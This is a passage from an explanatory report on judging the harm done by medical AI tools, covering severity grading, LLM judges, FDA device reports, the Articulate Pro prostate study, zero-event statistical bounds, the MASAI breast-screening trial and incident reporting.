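| All three must agree | 34% |

Wu and colleagues used the strictest rule, lowering an error by one grade unless all three physicians agreed. Their rates of severe error would probably be higher under a majority rule. Chen and colleagues took the middle of the three grades, except where a senior physician stepped in. A panel looking for the worst credible consequence has some reason to use the highest grade any member gives, since one member who can describe a realistic way the error could cause death may have noticed something the others missed.

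A one-grade disagreement about severity can change what a hospital has to do. On the English matrix, a low-likelihood harm rates 2 (tolerable) if the panel calls it considerable and 3 (undesirable) if the panel calls it major.

Some of this disagreement might be avoidable. Chen and colleagues report that clinicians differed over which omissions to count, how long an action could wait, and where moderate harm ends and severe harm begins. A panel could write down its answers to these questions before it starts grading. Its members could also grade alone before the discussion, so that the log records how much their grades differed.

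### Can AI judges replace clinicians?

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM as a judge. Wu and colleagues found that their LLM judge agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other (κ of 0.80 versus 0.78). But the LLM only checked whether an answer contained a particular action. Physicians had already graded how much harm each action, or its omission, could do.

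When Chen and colleagues asked an LLM to grade harm, it agreed with physicians much less on whether a decision was potentially unsafe (κ = 0.21) than on the final diagnosis (κ = 0.54). It called 50.0% of decisions unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians, despite instructions not to count merely theoretical worst cases. The physicians gave a lower grade to 71% of the decisions it graded as severe.

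These figures imply that the judge flagged about 72% of the decisions that the physicians considered unsafe, and that the physicians agreed with about one in three of its flags. A hospital that used it as a filter would miss more than a quarter of the unsafe decisions. The judge was a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a stronger one might do better. The physicians' judgments are also a weak reference standard, given how little the original raters agreed with each other.

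In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) had LLMs act as medical, ethical and legal experts who checked chatbot answers in stages. With access to reference documents, the system gave the same verdict as human experts on all three kinds of risk for 76 of 126 answers. The verdicts were only yes or no, and "medical risk" meant that an answer contained inaccurate information, so the system did not grade how much harm an answer could do.

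For now, LLMs look useful for sorting large numbers of outputs into severity grades that clinicians have already set. The evidence for letting LLMs set the grades is weak.

### When the more accurate tool does more harm

Severity grades matter most when a hospital has to choose between tools. Suppose Tool A and Tool B read the same 1,000 emergency chest scans. Tool A is wrong on 40 and Tool B on 80, so A is 96% accurate and B 92%. The table uses Wu and colleagues' weights of 1 for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one.

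| Error | Weight | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed blood clot in the lung (severe) | 24 | 20 | 5 |
| Missed pneumonia (moderate) | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| False flag that leads to a repeat scan (mild) | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| **Total errors** | | **40** | **80** |
| **Harm score** | | **570** | **300** |

A hospital that compared only accuracy would buy the more harmful tool. Tool A makes half as many errors as the other tool, but its expected harm is almost twice as high because it misses four times as many clots.

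The result depends on the weights. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because these kept the ranking of models stable, not because anyone had established that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, Tool A would score 90 and Tool B 105, so A would be the safer choice.

It also depends on which errors the radiologists catch.

| Errors that radiologists correct | Tool A | Tool B |
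|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 300 |
| 90% of all errors | 57 | 30 |
| 95% of missed clots and 50% of other errors | 69 | 96 |
| 80% of missed clots and 50% of other errors | 141 | 114 |

If radiologists are especially good at spotting clots and catch 95% of the missed ones, Tool A becomes safer. If they become slightly less careful and catch only 80%, Tool B is safer again. A hospital therefore needs the correction rate for each kind of error, because it could choose the wrong tool if it relied on an average over all errors.

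Chen and colleagues found that, on the Chinese hospital's cases, the open model Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its successful runs were also more likely to include a potentially unsafe decision. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of runs, but made a potentially unsafe decision in 35.2% of those successful runs.

### Harm reported to the FDA

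Some evidence of actual harm, as opposed to potential harm, comes from the FDA's public database of reports about medical devices that may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that malfunctioned in a way that could do so. One analysis found 266 reports about devices with machine learning between 2015 and October 2021. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) note in *From model failure to system harm* that 16% of these reports described actual harm, 9% disruption to care and 4% near misses. Most of the rest described problems that could have caused harm in other circumstances.

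A single mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. In 23 of the 43 reports of harm, the harm was extra X-ray exposure, usually because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. Few of the harms resembled a missed cancer. Two reports involved deaths. In one, a user had replaced the manufacturer's settings on an ultrasound machine, and the scan did not show that a heart valve was failing. The other was an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software, and the manufacturer could not confirm it.

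One of the diagnostic errors involved software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. It gave a reassuring result for a patient who had had a heart attack. A second analysis showed much poorer flow, and the patient needed an emergency procedure on the arteries.

The analysis also separated problems with the device from problems with how people used it.

| Problem | Reports | Reports with harm | Share with harm |
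|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Reports of use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of device problems (95% interval 2.5 to 7). This fits the idea that much of the danger arises from how clinicians interact with the software. But the reporting rules may exaggerate the difference. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause serious injury even if nobody was hurt, whereas a harmless user error with a working device may never be reported.

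A newer and larger analysis, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, but it does not settle how severe the errors are. Of these reports, 90.9% described malfunctions and 8.9% injuries. Two described deaths, which the reporters said were unrelated to the device. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports.

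The share of reports with harm is lower than in the earlier analysis, probably mostly because the two teams counted harm differently. Babic and colleagues used the FDA's categories, while the earlier researchers read the text of each report. By the FDA's categories, 26 of the earlier 266 reports (about 10%) were injuries or deaths, but the researchers found harm in 43.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives similar proportions, with 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All 489 reports concerned 36 of the 691 devices. The other 655 may be safe or little used, or their errors may not have been reported.

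Recalls also suggest that how devices are used matters. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices. Problems with use were the most common kind among the recalled devices, affecting 12 of them. Of all the devices with reported use problems, 39% were recalled, compared with 4% of those without. The estimate of this link is very uncertain, though, and a recall does not mean that a patient was harmed.

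None of these analyses can give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many times clinicians used the devices. Babic and colleagues also found that 32% of the reports lacked the date of the event and that none gave its location. They add that the category "malfunction" suits AI badly. A tool that performs worse on one group of patients may be running as its maker built it, so its errors may not look like malfunctions. Errors are also under-reported, especially those that take years to discover.

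NOHARM's 24.6% and the few dozen injuries concern different products, and the injury count includes only harm that somebody noticed, connected to the device and reported. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that clinicians catch nearly all the errors.

### From harmful advice to the patient

Studies that track what happens to AI advice in real care are more informative. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe one from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used an LLM to support decisions. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes.

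Clinicians had therefore kept at most 48 of the 115 out of the record, a correction rate of no more than 42%, compared with 90% in the earlier invented example of prostate biopsies. The setting was very different, and advice in the notes does not always become treatment. Still, this is one of the few real figures for how often clinicians stop harmful advice, and it gives little support for assuming in a hazard log that they nearly always do.

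The AI also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits (8.0%), so the number of visits in which it helped was almost equal to the number in which it gave harmful advice.

A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the AI. This is reassuring about harms that appear quickly, such as those from a badly treated infection, but two weeks was probably too short to show harm from a missed cancer.

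## What does a study period without observed harm show?

Jia and colleagues graded the misplaced marker as negligible because, in their experience of the tool so far, pathologists had found the cancer anyway. Articulate Pro, a study of Paige Prostate at three English hospitals published by Browning and colleagues in May 2026, gives the fullest account of that experience. The paper describes no patient harmed by the AI. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because 1,049 patients is a small sample for detecting a rare injury and nobody followed the patients up.

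### Four phases at three hospitals

The study ran for about two years from June 2022 at teaching hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Eleven pathologists took part, all specialists in urological disease. The researchers introduced the AI in steps, without randomising anyone, and compared the results.

| Phase | How pathologists worked | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without AI | 564 |
| 2 | Second read, small pilot | 48 |
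| 3 | Second read, with compulsory review of certain disagreements | 397 |
| 4 | Concurrent read | 604 |
| **Total** | | **1,613** |
| **With AI (phases 2 to 4)** | | **1,049** |

One hospital gave up phase 3 after 11 cases because the reviews and data entry took too long. The other two supplied the 386 cases in which the researchers compared diagnoses before and after the AI.

The pathologists and the AI disagreed often. Under the study's rules, 142 of the 386 cases (37%) went to a colleague or for further staining. Pathologists then changed the grade in 19 cases and the diagnosis in two. The two men whose diagnoses changed would otherwise have received benign reports. One had a low-grade cancer and was placed under surveillance. The other had atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a small area that looks suspicious but does not prove cancer, and his doctors kept monitoring his blood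 tests. These two changes and three of the 19 grade changes are the five that could have affected treatment.

In 10 of the 19 grade changes, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's first grade nor the AI's. In two of those ten, the AI had proposed a higher grade than the pathologist, and the review ended with a lower one. Much of the effect may therefore have come from the second look that the disagreement triggered.

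No expert panel checked whether the new grades were right. In one case the grade group rose from 2 to 3, which ruled out surveillance, and the patient had his prostate removed. The AI helped him get the treatment he needed if the new grade was correct, but he may have had an avoidable operation if the old one was.

Browning and colleagues estimate that using the AI across the UK, where 70,000 to 100,000 men have a prostate biopsy each year, would improve 3,000 to 5,000 reports a year. They give no matching estimate for harm, and they had no count of harm to scale up.

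### What the researchers set out to measure

The study did not assess patient outcomes. Browning and colleagues say it was not designed to detect the spread of cancer or deaths from it, and that such effects would take five to ten years of follow-up to establish. The study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), lists the primary outcome as immediate changes to reports and to patients' treatment plans.

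The entry also states that "there are no risks to patients in this study" because experts make all the decisions. This assumes that the pathologist is a perfect risk control, which a safety team would want to test.

The University of Oxford announced the results under the title *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*. The findings support part of that title. The software worked within NHS computer systems, the overall pattern of diagnoses did not shift noticeably, and some reports came faster. But a reader could easily take "safely" to mean that researchers had looked for injured patients and found none.

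### The AI's own errors

The researchers also scored the AI's output against the final diagnosis. They counted a false negative only if the AI flagged none of the slides in a case with cancer or ASAP.

| AI error | Second read (phase 3) | Concurrent read (phase 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged nothing in a case with cancer | 2 of 293 | 0 of 451 |
| Flagged nothing in a case with ASAP | 9 of 28 | 6 of 27 |
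| Flagged a benign case | 22 of 65 | 13 of 127 |

(The published tables classify one phase 4 case differently, so the last column adds up to 605 instead of 604.)

The AI missed very few cancers but over a quarter of the ASAP cases. Paige had not trained it to recognise ASAP as a separate category. Missing ASAP is usually less serious than missing cancer, but it still matters because men with ASAP are more likely to develop prostate cancer.

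These figures leave out most of the errors in Jia and colleagues' hazard log, which covers individual slides rather than whole cases. The study also provides no usable evidence about late or missing results. The researchers included only cases with a working AI result, excluded 14 because of problems with the AI platform, and did not record technical failures systematically.

### The rule of three

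Even if all 1,049 patients had been followed for long enough and the AI had harmed none of them, the true rate of harm could still be above zero. If the AI harmed 1 in 1,000 patients on average, a group of this size would include no harmed patients about 35% of the time.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) described a quick way to find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record. If each patient independently has a chance p of coming to harm, the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

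(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With no harm observed in 1,049 patients, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/1,049, or 0.29%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of observing no harm in that many patients would be below 5%. Across 70,000 to 100,000 biopsies a year, a rate of 0.29% would mean 200 to 290 patients harmed. These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true number could be zero.

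The bound depends somewhat on convention. The University of York's *single event* uses a two-sided interval, so at the upper limit there is only a 2.5% chance of observing no harm. This increases the 3 to about 3.7 and raises the bound for Articulate Pro to 0.35%, or 250 to 350 patients a year.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that studies that find no adverse events do not commonly report such a bound.

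In *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, a test on 100 consecutive patients, Paige Prostate detected every patient with cancer. The 95% interval for its sensitivity ran from 93% to 100%, so the result was still compatible with a miss rate of up to 7%. The AI later missed two cancers in Articulate Pro, a miss rate well within that range.

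By the same rule, a hospital would need 3,000 cases without harm to show that harm affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, and 30,000 to show that it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. The three hospitals together handle about 2,600 prostate biopsies a year, so they would need more than 11 years to reach 30,000.

### Harm per biopsy and harm per error

A low rate of harm per biopsy can mean that pathologists catch the AI's errors or that the AI seldom makes them. To judge how dangerous the errors are when they occur, a team has to divide the number of harms by the number of errors.

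Suppose the marker landed on benign tissue 20 times and no patient came to harm. The relevant sample size is 20, regardless of how many biopsies the pathologists read. The rule of three is slightly inaccurate for a sample this small, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the rate of harm per misplaced marker. Even if about one misplaced marker in seven led to harm, 20 harmless ones would not be very surprising.

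The table applies the exact formula to several possible denominators, assuming in each row that no patient came to harm.

| What the team counts | Number | Upper 95% bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cases read with AI | 1,049 | 0.29% |
| Cases read concurrently | 604 | 0.49% |
| Misplaced markers (invented) | 20 | 14% |
| Cases with cancer or ASAP in which the AI flagged nothing | 17 | 16% |
| Cases with cancer in which the AI flagged nothing | 2 | 78% |
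| Misplaced markers that Jia and colleagues describe | 1 | 95% |

Jia and colleagues lacked the operational data to calculate how often each hazard occurred, so nobody can tell how many misplaced markers their experience with the tool included.

The number of misplaced markers could have been useful. Pathologists used the AI on at least 8,500 slides during the study. If the AI correctly flagged cancer on a third of these, and misplaced the marker as often as in the test that Paige submitted to the FDA (8 times in 302), there would have been about 75 misplaced markers. If none of the 75 led to harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm per misplaced marker would fall to about 4%.

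Even that would be too optimistic, because in many of those patients other slides would have shown the cancer anyway, as they did in the one published example. A misplaced marker is evidence of how dangerous the hazard is only if missing the cancer on that slide would have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying an upper bound for how often a hazard occurs by an upper bound for harm per occurrence compounds the pessimism of both. With 20 misplaced markers in 1,049 cases, the upper bound for the hazard is about 2.8% of cases. Multiplying this by the 14% upper bound for harm per misplaced marker gives an upper bound of 0.39% for harm per case, whereas calculating it directly from the 1,049 cases without harm gives 0.29%.

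Whichever denominator a team uses, a clean record bears only on the likelihood of harm, not on its severity.

### Independent cases

The rule of three assumes that the 1,049 cases are independent. But 11 pathologists read them, an average of 95 cases each. If one pathologist tends to trust the marker too much, that habit affects all of that pathologist's cases, while the other ten may not have the same problem.

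Statisticians often allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per pathologist and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same pathologist. If ρ were only 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the 1,049 cases would carry about as much information as 184 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.29% to 1.6%. Nobody can estimate the real correlation from this record because it contains no cases of harm.

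For estimating how many pathologists have a dangerous habit, the sample size is 11. Even if the study found the habit in none of them, the upper bound on the share of pathologists who have it would be 24%.

Browning and colleagues also describe the 11 as a self-selected group with an interest in AI, and note that non-specialists diagnose most prostate biopsies in the UK. Non-specialists may gain more from the AI but may also catch fewer of its errors. The figure of 200 to 290 patients a year assumes that they would catch as many errors as the 11 did.

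The patients shared the same software as well, and a weakness for one rare growth pattern might not show up in 1,049 cases.

### A constant rate

The rule also assumes that the chance of harm stays the same during the study and afterwards. It probably changed within the study, because phase 4 lacked the second read and the compulsory reviews that protected patients in phase 3. A hospital that plans to use concurrent reads should therefore start from the 604 cases in phase 4, which give 350 to 500 patients a year instead of 200 to 290.

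Even the upper bound that the hospital calculated from a study with no observed harm could be too low if pathologists later check the AI's work less carefully. Suppose the AI harms 1 patient in 5,000 while pathologists are checking it closely. A study of 1,049 cases would then have an 81% chance of finding no harm. If the rate later rose to 1 in 100, it would be more than three times the hospital's bound.

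### Harm that nobody could see

The most damaging assumption is that observers would have noticed any harm. If they detect only a share d of the injuries, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). If they detect one injury in ten, it rises from 0.29% to 2.9%. If they detect none, a clean record gives no bound. Articulate Pro was close to this last case for overlooked cancers, which can take years to be discovered.

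The accuracy figures have a related weakness, because their reference standard was the pathologist's final diagnosis, made with the AI's help.

Pathologists reported 192 cases as benign in phases 3 and 4. Any cancer that slipped through completely must be among them.

- In 157 of these cases the AI flagged nothing. A cancer that both the AI and the pathologist overlooked would count as a true negative.
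- In the other 35 the AI flagged something and the pathologist disagreed. A cancer that the pathologist wrongly dismissed, perhaps because the marker was on healthy tissue, would count as a false alarm by the AI.

The second read offers some protection, because a pathologist who has already recorded a cancer exposes the AI's miss. This may be why both of the cancers the AI missed came to light in phase 3 rather than phase 4, but it could easily be luck. If the two misses had fallen at random among the 744 cancers, both would have landed in phase 3 about 15% of the time.

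The difference is larger in cases where the AI flagged nothing. Pathologists reported cancer or ASAP in 11 of 54 of these cases (20%) in phase 3 and in 6 of 120 (5%) in phase 4. One possible explanation is that some pathologists in phase 4 reported a doubtful spot as benign because they could see from the start that the AI had flagged nothing.

Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may instead have overthought the cases in phase 3 to avoid being caught out by the AI. Their baseline figures fit this explanation better. Pathologists diagnosed ASAP more often in phase 3 (7.3% of cases) than without AI (5.0%) or in phase 4 (4.5%).

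Comparison with the baseline is also a rough check that does not depend on the AI. The share of benign reports was 23% without AI and 21% with concurrent reads, so there is no sign that pathologists began to overlook cancers in large numbers. However, this comparison has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so it could not detect a few overlooked cancers per thousand patients. To find those, pathologists who had not seen the AI's output would have to re-read the benign cases.

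### Adding earlier evidence

The rule of three uses only the data from the study itself. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how probable each possible rate of harm seemed before the study, and updates it with the new cases.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use a beta distribution as the prior. It has two parameters, a and b, and carries about as much information as a harmful outcomes in a + b earlier cases. After n new cases without harm, a stays the same and b becomes b + n. When a is 1, the upper 95% bound is about

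3/(n + b).

A misplaced marker may lead a pathologist to call a cancerous slide benign. By the earlier estimate, this happened at most once in roughly 80 reads with a misplaced marker in Raciti and colleagues' reader study. Using that rate as the prior for the chance of this error gives a = 1 and b = 79. If pathologists in a hospital then see 20 misplaced markers and find the cancer every time, the bound on that chance is 3/(20 + 79), or 3%, and the average of the updated distribution is 1%.

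With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable, the same 20 markers give a bound of 13%. Nearly all the improvement on that bound comes from the experiment, so the result depends on how closely the experiment matches the hospital. The figure of 80 reads is rough, and conditions in the experiment differed from those in the hospital. A cautious team might therefore count the one reversal in full but give the harmless reads a quarter of their weight, which would make the bound about 7%.

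A neutral prior does not avoid the problem. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another standard choice, gives 9% for the same 20 markers instead of 13%. Winkler and colleagues show that such priors can give widely different results when no events have been observed, and that they are often unrealistic because they put half the probability on rates above 50%.

Their example shows how much an informative prior can lower the upper bound. A new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, and the old agent causes them in 0.15%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. If the prior is centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%, the bound falls to 0.11%. This prior is reasonable if the two agents are chemically similar. A hospital that used its pathologists' harm rate without AI as the prior for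 their harm rate with AI would be assuming much of what it wanted to find out.

Winkler and colleagues also object to using an upper bound as the best estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% when they used the average from a Bayesian analysis. The upper bound seems cautious, but it made a serious illness look less probable. A hospital comparing a tool's expected harm with its benefits should likewise use the average, and use the upper bound to judge how bad things could be.

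Earlier evidence justifies a tighter bound when it concerns the same event, comes from similar clinicians using the tool in a similar way, and rests on a diagnosis that did not depend on the AI. The team should also choose the prior before it sees the new results. For Paige Prostate, the reader study meets some of these conditions, but the harmless cases from Articulate Pro cannot simply be added to it, because a case counts toward n only if someone would have found out had it gone wrong.

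## How long does a wrong diagnosis take to come to light?

The harm from a wrong diagnosis can take anywhere from hours to years to appear. If an AI and a clinician both miss a stroke or sepsis, the patient usually gets worse within hours or days, often while still in hospital. A missed breast cancer tends to cause symptoms after months or years. Low-grade prostate cancer can go a decade or more without causing symptoms, and many men with it never fall ill from it. Browning and colleagues therefore estimate that studying the spread of prostate cancer, or deaths from it, requires five to ten years of follow-up.

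The best figures on delay come from breast screening, because screening programmes count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next screening round. Bennett, Sellars and Moss (2011), in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme*, counted them among women screened between 1997 and 2003 by the NHS, which invites women for screening every three years.

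| Time since the normal mammogram | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Share of the three-year total |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.55 | 19% |
| Second year | 1.13 | 39% |
| Third year | 1.22 | 42% |

These figures measure the time from a normal result, not from a mistake. Many of the tumours were probably too small to see on the mammogram, or not there yet. A tumour that was visible and overlooked may be found sooner.

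### What a one-year study would see

Suppose a hospital starts using an AI on 1 January and counts the patients it has harmed on 31 December. Patients arrive evenly through the year, so the hospital has followed the January patients for almost twelve months and the December patients for a few days. If delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m years, the share of harms that have appeared t years after the error is 1 − e^(−t/m). Averaged over all the arrival dates in a study of T years, this gives

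share seen = 1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m)).

The table applies the formula to two invented delays, one typical of an acute illness and one of a slow cancer.

| Mean delay | One-year study | Two-year study | One-year study plus five years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 5 years | 9% | 18% | 67% |

If the AI's first-year errors eventually harmed 10 patients with sepsis and 100 with cancer, the hospital would know of about 10 sepsis cases and 9 cancer cases at the end of that year. The two hazards would look about equally dangerous, although the cancer errors would eventually harm ten times as many people.

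The exponential distribution is only a convenient assumption, but the breast screening figures support the same conclusion. A study that followed every woman for a full year would find 19% of the interval cancers that appear within three years. If the women joined evenly through that year, their average follow-up would be six months, and the study would find roughly 9%.

Besides raising the rule-of-three bound, the delay makes the early cases unrepresentative, because fast-growing tumours tend to appear first.

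### False positives come to light sooner

False positives usually come to light sooner than false negatives because they lead to another test. A woman wrongly recalled after a mammogram has further scans and perhaps a biopsy, and typically learns within weeks that she does not have cancer. A woman whose cancer was missed is told that her result is normal and usually has no follow-up tests.

A new tool's early record will therefore overrepresent false positives relative to false negatives, which could lead a hospital to make the wrong correction. If staff complain about false alarms before anyone learns of a missed cancer, the hospital may raise the threshold for flagging a scan, and the AI will miss more cancers.

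Some false positives stay hidden too, because a prostate biopsy is often the last test before treatment. If the pathologist accepts the AI's false positive and the patient has his prostate removed, a laboratory can examine it and find no cancer. If he has radiotherapy instead, there is no removed prostate to examine, and his good health afterwards looks like a cure.

When a missed cancer appears, it is often hard to tell whether anyone made a mistake. *Hindsight is a wonderful thing* (Murphy, Hynam and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 6,000 women in England have an interval cancer each year, and that about 80% of them had no abnormality on the earlier mammogram. The researchers reviewed 78 interval cancers from their own hospital in Taunton. In 54 cases the earlier mammogram looked normal or benign, and in the other 24 it had subtle signs visible with hindsight. None looked obviously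 malignant. The reviewers knew that every woman had cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see, so even the 24 were not necessarily errors.

### A trial that waited for the missed cancers

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) followed women long enough to count interval cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to finish their own reading before switching on the AI's marks. This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%.

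The main danger was that the AI would give a cancer a low score. Only one reader would then examine the mammogram instead of two, and that reader would have seen the reassuring score. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites earlier studies in which the same AI version gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers.

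The results came out in three stages.

| Published | Women analysed | What the researchers counted | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 80,020 | Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| February 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| January 2026 | 105,915 | Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Lång and colleagues' 2023 report called AI-supported screening safe, mainly because it had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, above a preset minimum of 3. That minimum was low, since a rate of 4 per 1,000 would also have passed even though standard screening found 5.1.

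*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) was more encouraging. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, an increase of 29%, with almost no increase in false positives (772 against 765). Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

However, a count of detected cancers cannot show which cancers were missed. If the AI arrangement had found 100 extra slow-growing cancers but missed 24 aggressive ones that two radiologists would have caught, the early results would still have shown a gain of 76. The AI group had fewer detected invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram and more often become interval cancers. This is a small hint of such a trade, but the difference could easily be chance.

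The early results also could not show whether finding more cancers would reduce interval cancers. Lång and colleagues note that tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography, also finds more cancers, but that studies have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers' main safety aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did so.

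The results did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from about 33 fewer cancers to about 17 more than the 93 in the standard group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results as "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI, but the difference may be due to chance. Interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes were also less common with AI (43 against 59), though the researchers reported this only descriptively.

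The trial could answer the question because it did not depend on anyone suspecting an error. The cancer registry recorded the interval cancers, and the standard group showed how many to expect without the AI. A hospital that had introduced the AI without a comparison group would have seen 82 women with interval cancers and had no good way to tell whether the AI had raised or lowered the number.

The trial also took nearly five years from the first mammogram to the final results, and it followed women for only two years after screening. A similar study of low-grade prostate cancer would take much longer.

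### Harm from finding too much

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. If the two groups had the same underlying risk, most of the other 65 would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round or later, and those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused illness.

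Finding a cancer of that last kind is called overdiagnosis. Unlike a false positive, it is a correct diagnosis, but the patient may still have a breast or prostate removed because of a tumour that would never have hurt them.

Doctors cannot tell whether a particular patient was overdiagnosed. If she stays well after surgery, either the surgery saved her or she was never in danger. Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing groups over many years. If the standard group eventually catches up in its total number of cancers, the AI mostly found the extra cancers earlier. If the gap remains, some of them were probably harmless. That comparison may become harder in MASAI because many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and women from the standard group may now receive it too.

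The types of cancer found give some early evidence about overdiagnosis. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers (which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue) and the standard group had 45. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Most of the 23 extra cancers were high-grade (12) or intermediate (9), and the researchers accept that the intermediate ones could add to overdiagnosis. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive (100 in the AI group against 67 in the standard group).

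Overdiagnosis can also make a tool look better. MASAI's sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so a harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success.

The same doubt applies to the man in Articulate Pro whose diagnosis changed from benign to low-grade prostate cancer. The change may have spared him a dangerous delay, or it may lead to years of tests for a tumour that would never have harmed him. A hazard log needs a separate entry for overdiagnosis, because neither the patient nor the hospital will have an incident to report.

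### How errors reach a record

Outside a trial, somebody usually has to notice an error and write it down. In England there are several routes.

- **Incident reports.** Staff use a local system such as Datix. National data go to a service called LFPSE, which receives about 3 million records a year, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*.
- **Yellow Card reports.** Hospitals can report harm or near misses involving a device to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA.
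- **Discrepancy meetings.** Radiologists discuss missed or disputed findings so that colleagues can learn from them. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, calls these "events and learning meetings" and advises departments to discuss AI errors there.
- **Registries.** A cancer registry records the later diagnosis whether or not anyone blames the earlier one.
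- **Complaints and claims.** These depend on a patient or relative suspecting that something went wrong.
- **Recalls.** A manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product after finding a fault.

All but the registry depend on someone recognising a problem, and studies of ordinary hospital care suggest that staff often don't. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether their systems contained injuries that reviewers had already identified. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were absent, and for another 16% the answer was unclear. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

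A Dutch study found far fewer matches. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) started from 498 injuries that doctors had found by reviewing the records of 5,375 patients at 14 hospitals. Only 18 (3.6%) appeared in an incident report, complaint or legal claim. The researchers searched only reports from 2004, the year the patients were in hospital, so they would have missed later claims. The US hospitals could also count other surveillance systems, which may explain part of the difference.

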